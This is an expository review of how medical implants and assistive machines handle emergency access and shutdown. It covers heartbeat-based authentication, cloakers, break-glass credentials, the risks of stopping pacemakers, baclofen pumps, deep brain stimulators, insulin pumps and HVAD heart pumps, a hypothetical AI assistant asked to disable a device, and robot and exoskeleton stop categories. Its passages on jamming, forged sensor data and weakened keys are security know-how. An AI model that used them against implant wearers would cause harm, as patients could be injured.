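Under a stricter rule, the implant grants access only to equipment touching the patient's body. *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013) describes a system that uses the heartbeat as a temporary password. The programmer and the implant record the heart's electrical signal at the same time and measure the interval between beats. The finest details of each interval vary unpredictably and provide four random bits. The implant compares its bits with the programmer's and, if they are close enough, grants access until contact ends.

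The system has to tolerate some mismatch. Rostami and colleagues estimated that two readings from the same person disagree on the four bits 0.9%, 1.8%, 3.9% and 8.0% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four match for one beat is

0.991 × 0.982 × 0.961 × 0.920 ≈ 0.86

and the chance of a perfect match over 15 beats is 0.86¹⁵, or about 10%. An implant that demanded a perfect match would therefore reject a genuine crew nine times out of ten. The researchers instead gave more weight to errors in the reliable bits than in the unreliable ones. They calculated that a 15-second reading would wrongly reject a genuine programmer once in 10,000 attempts and wrongly accept a guess about 2.7 times in a billion. These figures come from databases of recordings made with electrodes on the skin, because the team had no measurements from implants.

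A heartbeat password fails if someone can read the heartbeat from a distance. Rostami and colleagues tested a well-known method that uses a video camera to detect changes in skin color, and found that it revealed no significant information about the password. That result covers one method from 2013, and *Attacks on Heartbeat-Based Security Using Remote Photoplethysmography* (2018) notes that researchers have since proposed many others. The way the devices exchange their readings can also be flawed. *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?* (Rostami, Burleson and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker who altered two messages in an earlier heartbeat scheme, IMDGuard, could cut its effective key from 129 bits to 86. Other cryptographers later reported serious weaknesses in Heart-to-Heart itself.

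The method can also fail for the patients who most need help. During some acute heart attacks, the heart signal goes flat and yields no random bits, so Heart-to-Heart opens the implant to any programmer. Its designers judged delay much more dangerous to such a patient than an attack on the device. The scheme suits pacemakers, which already measure the heart, but a nerve stimulator would need substantial changes to use it.

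Denning and colleagues proposed the cloaker, a bracelet-like device that makes an implant ignore every programmer except those on an approved list. In an emergency, an ambulance crew can take the cloaker off, and the implant then accepts commands from anyone. The same happens if the cloaker is lost, breaks or runs out of battery. The design therefore fails open, unlike a password carried on a card, which locks the crew out if the card is missing.

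The implant must detect whether the patient is wearing the cloaker. In the version the researchers simulated, the two devices exchange encrypted messages at intervals, and the implant allows open access when the messages stop. More frequent messages give an emergency crew access sooner but use more of the implant's battery. A pulse sensor in the cloaker prevents it from locking out the crew when it is in the patient's handbag instead of being worn.

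An attacker could jam the messages so that the implant opens while the patient is still wearing the cloaker. Denning and colleagues suggested unpredictable timing, an alarm, or having the cloaker jam the attacker. Rostami, Burleson and colleagues caution that defensive jamming can disrupt other radio equipment and break the law. Patients may also forget to wear the cloaker or dislike being constantly reminded of their illness. Denning and colleagues tested the idea only in software and said that nobody should deploy it yet.

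Hospitals use the term "break-glass" credential, after the pane in front of a fire alarm, for a password that overrides normal access rules in an emergency. Such a password keeps out strangers and can show who used it. But a patient may lose the bracelet that carries it, and a crew abroad may be unable to reach the doctor who knows it. Staff also make more mistakes with a procedure they rarely use, particularly under stress.

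Siddiqi and colleagues try to reduce these problems by combining credentials with physical contact. A paramedic authenticates a smart card and reader at the start of a shift. In an emergency without an internet connection, she enters her PIN and holds the reader against the patient's skin, and the implant sends the reader a temporary key through the patient's body. The implant stores a signed copy of each command that changes its settings, so she cannot later deny having sent it. In the researchers' evaluation, the protocol added less than 7% to the implant's energy use. Manufacturers would still need to agree on a common reader, and a paramedic whose authentication had expired would have to reconnect first.

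An external mediator is a separate device that checks the programmer for the implant. It has a larger battery and more computing power than the implant, so it can run stronger checks. If the mediator is missing or broken, the emergency crew may get no access at all. The cloaker avoids this problem because the implant allows access when the cloaker is absent.

The manufacturer can also control emergency access, through a remote system or a help line. It can verify callers and keep good records, but the ambulance crew has to get through and wait for an answer, and the service may not cover the country they are in. Siddiqi and colleagues describe a scheme in which paramedics register with the manufacturer beforehand, but a patient who collapses far from home would probably be treated by a crew that had not registered.

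### Whether one mechanism can do everything

*Balancing Security and Safety*, a 2026 review by James, Schmitt and colleagues, argues that no mechanism does best on all three of security strength, the time a clinician needs to intervene successfully, and accountability, meaning how clearly people can later establish who did what. It claims that in every known class of mechanism, strengthening security beyond some threshold slows the clinician down.

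James and colleagues argued for this claim but did not measure it. They describe their conclusions about workflow and stress as theoretical deductions, drawn partly from research on other kinds of digital health technology because few studies cover implants in emergencies. They limited the review to implants and excluded AI, so it provides little direct evidence about insulin pumps worn outside the body or software assistants.

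Part of the claim is almost true by definition, since any check takes some time. The delay matters to a patient only if it is long enough to cause harm. Fifteen seconds spent reading a heartbeat might make no difference to a crew that needs a minute to unpack its equipment, but an unanswered help line could be fatal. The trade-off is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is. Researchers could measure it by timing crews in simulated emergencies while a separate team attacked the same mechanisms.

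The review is more persuasive on who bears the remaining risk. Proximity-based access leaves that risk with the patient, because anyone nearby is treated as authorized. Break-glass credentials move liability to the clinician who decides to use them. Other systems infer an emergency from the patient's location or vital signs, as Heart-to-Heart does when the signal goes flat, so the risk comes from the algorithm's mistakes. James and colleagues therefore want regulators to set a maximum access time and require a record of every emergency override, including failed ones.

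### An AI assistant and a distressed wearer

Suppose an AI assistant can send commands to a device, and the frightened wearer asks it to switch the device off. The case is hypothetical, and the consensus statements on deactivation address clinicians, not software. An argument for obeying would need four premises:

1. The device is endangering the wearer.
2. Disabling it would end the danger.
3. The assistant knows the device's state.
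4. The assistant has authority to disable it, or necessity supplies that authority.

Distress is poor evidence for the first premise. A defibrillator's shocks hurt even when they save the patient's life, and low glucose can itself make someone confused and afraid. But a wearer may notice a burn or a smell of smoke that no sensor detects. More importantly, an adult with capacity doesn't have to prove that a treatment is dangerous before refusing it. The assistant needs to establish danger only if it relies on necessity instead of consent.

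Disabling the device may also replace one danger with another, because the body can depend on what the device delivers. The assistant could address this by doing less, for example by pausing delivery for half an hour or turning off a defibrillator's shocks while leaving its pacing on. But necessity excuses only what the emergency requires, so if a pause is enough, necessity cannot justify the original request for a complete shutdown.

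The assistant can judge the device's state only from the data it receives, which may be late, wrong or forged. Acting on such data is defensible when a mistake is easy to reverse, because human clinicians also act on incomplete information and waiting for certainty can be the worst choice. If acting on a false reading could kill the wearer, the assistant needs an independent check, such as a finger-prick glucose test or a person who can examine the wearer.

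The speaker's authority is the hardest premise to establish. The assistant may not know whether the speaker is the wearer, whether someone is coercing her, or whether she has capacity. If a distressed request is enough, anyone who can imitate one can switch off the device. But an assistant that treated every upset wearer as incompetent would reverse the legal presumption of capacity and remove her right to refuse when she wanted to use it. The presumption should carry most weight for commands that the wearer could give herself and can easily undo. Under Lampert and colleagues' rule, graver choices need more proof of capacity, which favors bringing in a clinician when a command could kill her.

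An insulin pump is the easiest case, because the wearer can normally suspend it herself and the assistant only carries out her instruction. If her glucose is low, necessity supports suspending the pump even if she is too confused to consent. Suspension won't remove the insulin already under her skin, so the assistant should also tell her to take sugar and call for help if she doesn't respond. If her glucose is high, stopping the insulin would make things worse, and the assistant should tell her so before acting. If she insists, a short suspension that ends automatically would limit the damage.

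The assistant should not send a command to disable a pacemaker. If the wearer depends on pacing, she could die before anyone could correct a mistake. The pacemaker itself rarely endangers her, so necessity seldom justifies disabling it, which leaves consent. She may well have the right to stop pacing, but that right doesn't require an assistant to act on one conversation. The assistant should pass her request to a clinician immediately, as a request to end treatment and not merely as a symptom of distress. Her right then depends on a clinician being available, which is a real drawback, but a delay of hours to confirm an informed decision is easier to justify than a death caused by a misunderstanding.

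The wearer of an ankle monitor cannot consent to its removal on the court's behalf, so an assistant without the court's permission would have to justify removing it by necessity. Suppose his home is on fire and he is afraid to leave because of his curfew. Switching off the monitor would not get him out, and it would erase the record of why he left and might make him harder to find. The assistant should tell him to leave, call the fire service and notify the supervising agency. If an electronic lock were holding his door shut, necessity would justify opening the door so he could escape, while leaving the monitor on.

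## When switching a device off is itself dangerous

Switching off a device can injure its wearer, even when the person doing it is authorized to. Designers therefore choose a safe state in advance, which is the condition the device should enter after a fault to minimize harm to the wearer. The safe state is often "off", but a pacemaker whose wearer has no adequate heartbeat of her own should keep pacing, even if only at a fixed rate.

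A fail-safe device ends up in its safe state after a fault or loss of power. Older heart pumps that push blood in pulses come close to this. They contain one-way valves, so blood cannot run backward through a stopped pump and the patient's own heart can keep up some circulation (Köhne, 2020, *Review and reflections about pulsatile ventricular assist devices from history to future*).

A fail-secure device keeps its restriction in place when it fails, like an electronic lock that stays bolted during a power cut. Whether this is safe depends on who is behind the door.

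A fail-operational device keeps delivering its essential function after a fault. The portable driver for EXCOR, a heart pump worn outside the body, has two identical drive systems in case one fails, but its batteries last six hours at most.

These terms apply to a particular danger, not to a device as a whole. An insulin pump that stops when it loses power is fail-safe against an overdose, but it leaves the wearer without insulin.

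### The person and the moment

The same model of device can have different safe states for different people. Most patients with an implanted heart pump cannot do without it, but *Structural Heart Interventions in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices* reports that 1–2% recover enough for doctors to deactivate it. Doctors first slow the pump until almost no blood flows through it and check that the heart copes. Among patients at one center whose pumps were deactivated, 90% were alive without a transplant or a new pump after one year, and 77% after three years.

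The safe state can also change within hours for the same person. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, some insulin pumps suspend background insulin for up to two hours when the sensor detects low glucose, then resume at the programmed rate. The pump should withhold insulin while glucose is low, but not for the rest of the night.

Losing an insulin pump's controller at the wrong moment can be as dangerous as losing the pump. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two adults who had severe low glucose about an hour after their pumps lost the wireless connection to the controller. In both cases, the controller had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. The researchers also suspected exercise as a cause in one case and an accidental extra dose in the other. Both people recovered. Designers planning for a lost connection therefore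 have to consider what the controller was doing when the connection failed.

### Loss of pacing

Patients who depend on a pacemaker have the least time. If the heart stops, blood pressure may halve within three seconds of the last beat and settle at 10–20 mmHg after about 10 to 15 seconds, according to *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope*. The brain then gets almost no blood. People lose consciousness within 30 seconds of an abrupt circulatory arrest, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. Unless an adequate natural rhythm takes over, the patient needs resuscitation and often temporary pacing from outside the body.

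Estimates of how many patients depend on pacing vary widely. *Management of radiation oncology patients with a pacemaker or ICD* gives a figure of about 10% of people with a pacemaker or defibrillator, with a range from 2% to 63%. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in how studies test for dependence. *Pacemaker Dependency after Cardiac Surgery* found that some studies lowered the pacing rate to 30 beats per minute and others to 40, and that they waited between 10 and 30 seconds for a natural rhythm. A note in a patient's file that she is "not dependent" is therefore weak evidence that her pacemaker can be switched off safely.

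Even a backup mode can harm patients who depend on the device. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers switch to Safety Mode, a backup for critical failures, when battery problems force them to restart three times within 48 hours, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. A battery manufacturing problem made some pacemakers more likely to enter this mode. Once a pacemaker is in Safety Mode, it cannot leave, and doctors cannot adjust the mode's settings.

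In Safety Mode, the pacemaker may detect heartbeats only by measuring between the tip of the wire in the heart and the metal case in the chest. *A Fortuitous Syncope. The pitfalls of Integrated Bipolar Defibrillator Leads* (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008) puts that distance at 100–150 mm, compared with up to about 8 mm when both electrodes are in the tip of the wire. With the wider gap, the pacemaker also picks up electrical signals from the chest muscles, and if it registers them as heartbeats, it withholds pacing. The paper describes a patient who fainted for this reason, although that patient had a defibrillator with a different electrode arrangement.

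Boston Scientific reported two deaths among patients who depended on their pacemakers and whose devices had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The injury figure may include operations to replace pacemakers early, so it probably overstates how often pacing failed. FDA advises deciding whether to replace a pacemaker based on the patient's pacing needs and the harm Safety Mode could do.

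### Baclofen withdrawal

A baclofen pump delivers the drug baclofen into the fluid around the spinal cord to treat severe spasticity, in which overactive reflexes keep the muscles tight. The drug reduces the nerve signals behind those reflexes. If the supply stops abruptly, the spasticity returns and can become worse than before treatment. In severe cases the patient develops a high fever and seizures, muscle tissue breaks down, and several organs fail.

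When a baclofen pump stops, death can follow within hours to a few days, according to *Baclofen for Spasticity in Multiple Sclerosis*. In the treatment's first nine years on the market, the manufacturer received 27 reports of withdrawal, and six of those patients died. That proportion, 22%, probably overstates the risk to someone whose pump stops, because doctors are more likely to report severe cases than mild ones.

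*Intrathecal baclofen withdrawal syndrome* (Mohammed and Hussain, 2004) describes a 24-year-old man with cerebral palsy who developed a high fever, kidney failure and then failure of several organs after his baclofen supply stopped. Withdrawal can look like sepsis and several other emergencies, so a doctor who doesn't know the pump has stopped may treat the wrong illness.

A baclofen pump may also stop delivering the drug without warning. Missed refills, expired batteries, programming errors and damaged catheters are the usual causes, but *An unusual intrathecal baclofen pump failure thirteen months after implantation* describes a pump that delivered too little for some time and then failed, initially without an alarm. The main treatment for withdrawal is to give baclofen again, by mouth or into the spinal fluid, according to *Severe Case of Intrathecal Baclofen Withdrawal*. Anyone who deliberately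 stops a working pump therefore needs another supply of the drug ready.

### Loss of deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. After years of treatment, a sudden loss of stimulation can leave the patient almost unable to move, with a fever and signs of muscle damage. Changing Parkinson's medication is not enough to reverse this. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German guideline, describes onset within hours to days and recovery once effective stimulation resumes. The guideline rates the evidence as weak because it consists of a few case reports and case series.

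Most patients who lose stimulation do not become this ill. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* reviewed 210 patients, 28 of whom had a battery shut down. Most of the 28 had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care. The study reports this as 1.4% of all 210 patients, most of whom never lost stimulation. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to switch off a stimulator is three out of 28, or about 11%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 2% to 28%, because there were so few cases. Medication dose before surgery did not predict who would go into withdrawal.

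Restoring stimulation quickly appears to matter. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* lists one patient who died after surgeons replaced his stimulator late, and two who died after surgeons removed infected stimulators without replacing them. Several others recovered when stimulation resumed. The infections may have contributed to two of the deaths, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the delay mattered. *Diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson´s disease* recommends battery checks every three to six months, which would prevent some accidental shutdowns but not deliberate ones.

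### Interrupted insulin

An interrupted insulin pump usually leaves more time to respond than a failed pacemaker. But the wearer has no long-acting insulin to fall back on, so ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, may develop within four to six hours, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*.

A hospital case shows how easily people can miss an interruption in insulin delivery. *Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction* (Baird, 2009) describes a 14-year-old girl who restarted her pump after treatment for ketoacidosis. An hour later, nurses found that the insulin was out of date and replaced it. Five hours after that, her ketones were rising again, though another common blood test was still normal. Doctors suspected a faulty pump and later replaced it.

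*Diabetes and technology*, a guide for doctors, advises giving another form of insulin within an hour of stopping a pump. That is before ketones are likely to appear, but someone has to know the pump has stopped. A sleeping patient may not notice until ketones are already likely.

### The HVAD heart pump

Medtronic's HVAD is a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that moves blood from the heart's main pumping chamber to the aorta, the body's largest artery. A cable through the skin connects it to a controller and batteries. The HVAD spins continuously and has no valves. Köhne explains that if such a pump stops, blood flows back through it from the aorta into the heart. Pressure in the heart rises and the organs receive less blood.

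How quickly a patient is harmed when a heart pump stops depends partly on how well their own heart still works. *Inpatient Specialist Palliative Care in Patients With Left Ventricular Assist Devices* describes a 72-year-old man who went into what was effectively cardiac arrest after disconnecting his LVAD's batteries. He regained consciousness in intensive care. It was unclear whether he had disconnected the batteries on purpose. Other patients have had no symptoms when their pumps stopped.

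Medtronic stopped selling its HVAD heart pump on June 3, 2021, when about 4,000 patients had one (Medtronic, 2021). One reason was a higher rate of stroke and death than with other pumps. In a trial of 446 patients, 29.7% of those with the HVAD had a stroke, compared with 12.1% of those with a competing pump (*Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*). The other reason was that a stopped HVAD might restart late or not at all. FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) cited more than 100 complaints about restarting, involving 14 deaths and 13 pump removals.

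More cases followed. Medtronic's *Approval of HVAD™ Controllers with Updated Software* (2025) gives totals up to March 2025 and separates three groups of pumps with higher failure rates.

| Group | Pumps distributed | Delays or failures to restart | Related deaths | Probability of a restart problem within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 316 | 13 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Subgroup 2 | 174 | 47 | 15 | 31.0% |
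| Subgroup 3 | 1,026 | 55 | 16 | 5.3% |
| All other pumps | 21,511 | 168 | 37 | 0.5% |

Altogether there were 283 events and 72 related deaths, about one death for every four events. The true proportion may be lower, because patients may not have reported short delays that did no harm. Of the 115 events in the three subgroups, Medtronic classed 31 as stops without symptoms. A pump in subgroup 2 was about 60 times as likely as an ordinary HVAD to have a restart problem within three years, so the risk of stopping a pump depends partly on its serial number.

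Removing an HVAD requires surgery, which has its own risks. Both Medtronic and FDA advised against removing working pumps as a precaution. In 2025, Medtronic still counted about 1,320 patients worldwide who relied on an HVAD.

Ordinary maintenance can also stop the pump. Replacing the controller interrupts the pump's power, and *Controller and battery changes due to technical problems related to the HVAD®* notes that the patient has no pump support until someone connects the new one. Medtronic therefore tells patients not to change the controller themselves unless a high-priority alarm or their clinical team directs them to. A "Controller Fault" alarm is only medium priority and does not mean that the pump is about to stop, so a patient or software agent that responded by replacing the controller could turn a minor fault into an emergency.

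For patients in the high-risk subgroups, Medtronic recommends changing controllers only under a clinician's supervision, with equipment ready to support circulation immediately. Its newer controller first makes two attempts to restart the pump with gradually increasing voltage. If both fail, it applies the maximum voltage immediately on each of the next 28 attempts. Disconnecting and reconnecting the power returns the controller to the gentler attempts, so Medtronic no longer recommends this step after five failures. The new controller may still fail to restart some pumps.

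Settings can also prevent a restart. Medtronic's *HeartWare™ HVAD™ system product advisory* includes a January 2025 warning about controllers that staff had accidentally left in manual start mode, so pumps connected to them did not start automatically.

### When to disengage

Whoever decides whether to stop a device can make two mistakes. They can leave it running when it is unsafe, or stop it when it is working properly. Let p be the probability that continued operation is unsafe, H_on the harm of continuing when it is unsafe, and H_off the harm of disengaging when it was safe. Suppose that disengaging from unsafe operation costs nothing, and that continuing safe operation does no harm. The expected harms are then

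continuing: p × H_on

disengaging: (1 − p) × H_off

Disengaging is better when p × H_on is greater than (1 − p) × H_off, which rearranges to

p > H_off / (H_on + H_off).

For example, if H_on is 10 on an arbitrary scale of harm and H_off is 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. The device should stop if the probability of a fault is above that, even if it is probably working properly. If H_off is 20 instead, the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67, so a 50% probability of a fault does not justify stopping.

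The assumption that stopping is free when operation is unsafe fails for most of the devices described here. A patient who depends on pacing is harmed by a stop whether or not the pacemaker was faulty. Let D be the harm of disengaging when operation was unsafe. The rule becomes

p > H_off / (H_on + H_off − D), provided that D is less than H_on.

With H_on = 10, H_off = 2 and D = 6, the threshold doubles from 0.17 to 0.33. If D is at least as large as H_on, stopping is never better, even when the fault is certain. Following the simple rule can therefore be dangerous. With H_off = 20, its threshold for stopping is 0.67, but if stopping does 20 units of harm whether or not there is a fault, the device should keep running even when it is certainly unsafe.

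Both versions also assume that someone can estimate p and measure all the harms on the same scale, which is difficult. The chance of a restart failure is known roughly for groups of HVADs but not for one patient's pump on a given day, and there is no agreed way to compare the harm of a seizure with that of a day in hospital. The rule minimizes average harm, so a designer who wants to avoid deaths above all has to give them more weight. It also leaves out consent, although a patient with capacity may refuse a treatment even when the calculation favors continuing it.

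An attacker may also be able to forge the evidence that p depends on. If the threshold is low, a few false readings might be enough to stop the device. A high threshold lets the attacker keep an unsafe device running by hiding less of the evidence of a real fault. A designer can reduce the risk of a false stop by requiring evidence from two independent sensors before a stop that could be fatal.

The rule offers only two choices, but others are often available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which applies similar reasoning to medical treatment, derives two thresholds for deciding whether to withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. A device could likewise prompt for a finger-prick glucose test when the evidence is unclear. Testing makes sense only if the result will arrive before the harm occurs, which rules it out for many pacing failures.

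A short pause is another option, because H_off usually grows the longer the device is off. Suppose that wrongly suspending insulin for half an hour does 0.5 units of harm and wrongly suspending it all night does 20. If H_on is still 10, the threshold is about 0.05 for the short pause and 0.67 for the long one. Weak evidence can therefore justify a brief suspension without justifying a shutdown, which supports the time limit on automatic suspension for low glucose.

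### What a designer has to specify

A designer has to specify the safe state for each phase of operation, how long that state stays safe, and who must arrive before it stops being safe. The table gives examples for an insulin pump and the HVAD.

| Device and phase | Safe state | How long it stays safe | Who has to be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, glucose low | Insulin suspended | Up to two hours in existing systems | Someone who can give sugar if glucose keeps falling |
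| Insulin pump, delivery has failed | Pump off, insulin by another route | About an hour before the new insulin is due | The wearer or a caregiver with an insulin pen |
| HVAD, medium-priority alarm | Pump running | Long enough to call the clinic, if no other fault develops | The heart-pump team, which decides what to do next |
| HVAD, controller change | None while the pump is stopped | No dependable margin | A team that can support circulation, before the change begins |
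| HVAD, heart has recovered | Pump off after supervised tests | Possibly years | Doctors who check for returning heart failure |

The time limit has to be longer than the time help takes to arrive. Manufacturers can typically replace a broken insulin pump within 24 hours, according to *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, but ketones may appear within six hours. The guideline therefore advises every pump user to keep insulin pens in reserve. An ambulance crew may have a similar problem with an LVAD. *Common Complications and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Özkan and colleagues, 2023) advises checking the cable and power first, and notes that patients usually carry a spare controller and power source. It also warns that alarms stop once the batteries are empty, so the absence of an alarm does not mean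 the pump is working.

If switching a device off could harm someone before help arrives, "off" cannot be the safe state. Such a device has to keep its essential function going after a fault, for example by falling back to a fixed dose, and it should not accept a remote command to stop completely. Machines that hold or move a person need a controlled stop sequence, because cutting the power can drop or trap the person.

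## Stopping robots and exoskeletons without injuring the person

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the machine's power. The choice of category matters most when the machine is touching someone, carrying something or supporting a person's weight.

### The three stop categories

A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop, because each joint of the arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest along that path before losing power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards to hold the arm still. According to Rainbow Robotics' *stop category*, if a joint moves when it should be standing still,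 the robot switches to a category 0 stop.

Removing power from a motor doesn't necessarily stop the machine. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that a drive without torque coasts to a stop only if no outside force acts on it. Gravity pulls on a raised arm, so the arm also needs brakes or a counterweight.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, according to *Stop Categories*, although a Canadian standard also permits category 2. A protective stop is normally automatic, as when a light curtain or laser scanner detects someone entering the robot's space and signals the robot to stop.

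An emergency stop button cannot replace a sensor, because it works only if somebody notices the danger in time and can reach the button. A worker whose arm the robot has pinned may be unable to reach it. ManualsLib's robot manual *Robot stopping functions* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not substitute for safeguarding.

Manufacturers assign the stop categories differently. Universal Robots makes the emergency stop on its arms category 1 and the protective stop, which it calls a safeguard stop, category 2. On ABB's IRC5 controller, both functions trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An emergency stop button can therefore cut the power immediately on one robot and only after a controlled stop on another, so staff who move between machines need to know which type of stop each one uses.

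### Choosing a stop for the situation

The table applies the categories to an arm pressing on a worker, a robot holding a load overhead, and a walking exoskeleton in mid-step.

| Situation | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: stop, then cut power | Category 2: stop and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pressing on a worker | The motors stop pushing, but the brakes may hold the arm in place | The arm may press further before it stops | The motors may keep pressing |
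| Load held overhead | The arm may swerve, and a gripper that needs power drops the load | The arm stops smoothly, and the brakes and gripper must then hold without power | The motors and gripper keep holding the load |
| Exoskeleton in mid-step | Free joints give way, and locked joints may topple the wearer | The wearer is safe only if the sequence ends in a posture that needs no power | The legs hold their position, but a wearer on one foot can still fall |

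For the pressing arm, category 0 is usually the best of the three, because a category 1 stop keeps the arm on its programmed path, which here leads into the worker. Heavy, fast robots are an exception if their motors can slow the arm in a shorter distance than the brakes can, so the designer has to measure both distances.

None of the categories releases the worker, so the force has to be low enough before the stop begins. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, distinguishes between contact that clamps part of the body and contact that only pushes it away. The standard limits the pressure and force of such contact. A robot could also back away slightly after touching someone, but it would need power to move, and a controller that had just driven the arm into a person might not be reliable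 enough to control that movement.

For the overhead load, category 1 suits an emergency, provided the gripper stays closed without power. Category 2 suits a routine pause, when the machine can stay powered. The new ISO 10218 also requires a safe function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, which must not release the load unintentionally. IBF Solutions says this should discourage staff from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

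The exoskeleton needs a controlled sequence that puts both feet on the ground, or the wearer in a chair, before the power goes off. An ordinary category 1 stop on a robot arm ends when the arm stops moving, but a wearer stopped on one leg could still fall.

### Freeing a trapped person

A robot's brakes commonly engage when the power goes off, so an arm with no power can still pin someone. Restoring power may move the arm in the wrong direction. Rescuers therefore need a way to move it by hand, which usually means releasing the brakes. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, has one clause on movement without drive power and another on how the instruction handbook should explain it.

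Releasing the brakes can make things worse if the arm is pressing on the worker from above, because its weight comes down on him as soon as the shoulder brake is released. Rescuers should first support the arm with a hoist or enough colleagues, then release whichever joint lets it swing away from him. A control that releases one joint at a time makes this possible, while one that releases every joint is quicker but lets the whole arm sag. Nobody should be able to restart the robot remotely while rescuers have their hands on it.

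The equivalent task with an exoskeleton is getting the person out of the straps. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Exoskeletons Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) advises employers to plan how to remove a device quickly after a fire, a fall or an electrical fault, and to make sure coworkers know how to help without causing further injury. A paralyzed user lying on the floor probably cannot get out alone, although a worker who can use their legs may be able to.

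### The cost of a slower decision

A protective stop takes effect only after the sensor has detected the person, the software has processed the signal and the robot has come to rest. The person keeps walking during all of this. The robot therefore has to start stopping while the person is at least this far away:

distance = approach speed × (detection time + processing time + stopping time) + safety margin

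Safety engineers commonly assume an approach speed of 1,600 mm/s for someone walking. Suppose a factory replaces a light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognizes people, and the network adds 200 ms of processing. The extra distance is

1,600 mm/s × 0.2 s = 320 mm.

If the robot is also moving toward the person at 250 mm/s, the highest value ISO 10218 allows for its reduced-speed function, it covers another 50 mm in that time, for a total of 370 mm. The network may recognize people more accurately than the curtain did, but that doesn't shorten the distance. In a cramped workshop, it may be better to leave the curtain connected to the protective stop and use the camera only to slow the robot earlier.

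Delay also matters for an exoskeleton, and extra separation can't compensate for it because the device is attached to the body. A joint turning at 120° per second moves another 24° during a 200 ms delay, which could take a knee from slightly bent to a position where it no longer supports the wearer.

### How the Levio emergency stop works

Kyriazis, Refai and van der Kooij (2026), in *Levio*, describe a stop circuit in enough detail to trace it from the button to the motor. Levio is a research device for people who lift things at work. The University of Twente team built it by replacing the springs in a commercial back exoskeleton with two motors, one at each hip, which help the wearer straighten up.

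The circuit's main component is a contactor, a heavy-duty switch between the battery and the rest of the electronics. An electromagnetic coil keeps it closed. The emergency button is "normally closed", meaning it conducts electricity until someone presses it.

1. During normal use, a small converter draws power from the battery side of the contactor and sends 12 volts through the button to the coil.
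2. Someone presses the button, which interrupts the current to the coil.
3. The coil loses its magnetism, and the contactor opens.
4. The battery, which runs at 36 to 42 volts, no longer supplies the two motor controllers or the computer.
5. The motors stop producing torque, whatever the computer last told them to do.

This is a category 0 stop. The button cuts the coil's supply directly, so a software bug, a learned controller or an intruder who has taken over the computer cannot keep the motors running after someone presses it. A broken wire in the coil circuit also cuts power to Levio's motors.

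Pressing the button has no effect if the contactor's contacts weld together, so the button's reliability depends partly on how often that happens.

If Levio's motion sensors briefly give invalid data, its software keeps using the last valid reading. If the fault persists, or a critical communication link fails, the software commands zero torque and ends active control. This response requires a working computer and working motor controllers, so the team added a button that works without them.

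Levio's wearers can tolerate a loss of power because they can stand and bend without the device's help. The team chose motors with low gearing so the wearer could still turn the joints by hand when the power was off. With the motors on but commanded to zero torque, the device resisted movement with only about 2 to 3 newton-meters (Nm) of turning force.

A sudden stop in mid-lift still shifts load onto the wearer's back. Participants lifted a 10 kg disc, and Levio gave them an average of 37.7 Nm of help as they straightened up. That is about the turning force of a 10 kg weight held 38 cm in front of the hips, so if the power failed at that moment, the wearer's back would suddenly have to take on roughly the load of a second disc. The tests involved nine people aged 25 to 31, so they are weak evidence of how an older worker with a bad back would cope.

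### The same circuit on a paralyzed user

If a manufacturer put Levio's circuit into an exoskeleton that holds up someone with a spinal cord injury, pressing the button would remove the torque from the hips and knees. Joints that turn freely without power let Levio's wearer walk away, but they would fold under a person who cannot stand using their own muscles. The same thing would happen when the software responded to a lasting sensor fault by setting the torque to zero.

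The normally closed button would also become a hazard in a walking exoskeleton, because a broken wire would trigger a stop and could drop the user on a staircase. With Levio, the same fault only means that a worker loses some help with lifting. The threshold for disengaging a walking exoskeleton is therefore higher than for Levio, since a mistaken stop does much more harm.

Keeping the computer powered would allow a delayed version of the circuit, though it would not solve this by itself. The button would signal the controller to lower the user into a sitting position, and a separate timer would cut the motor power a few seconds later, even if the controller had not done so. During those seconds, however, a faulty controller could still drive the motors and force a joint past its range. A shorter delay limits that danger but may cut the power before the user is down. Mechanical stops at the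 ends of each joint's range would make the longer delay more acceptable.

### Lowering, locking and sitting down

Manufacturers of walking exoskeletons have chosen different ways to handle a loss of power. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (2017) compares ReWalk, Indego and Ekso, three exoskeletons the FDA had cleared by then.

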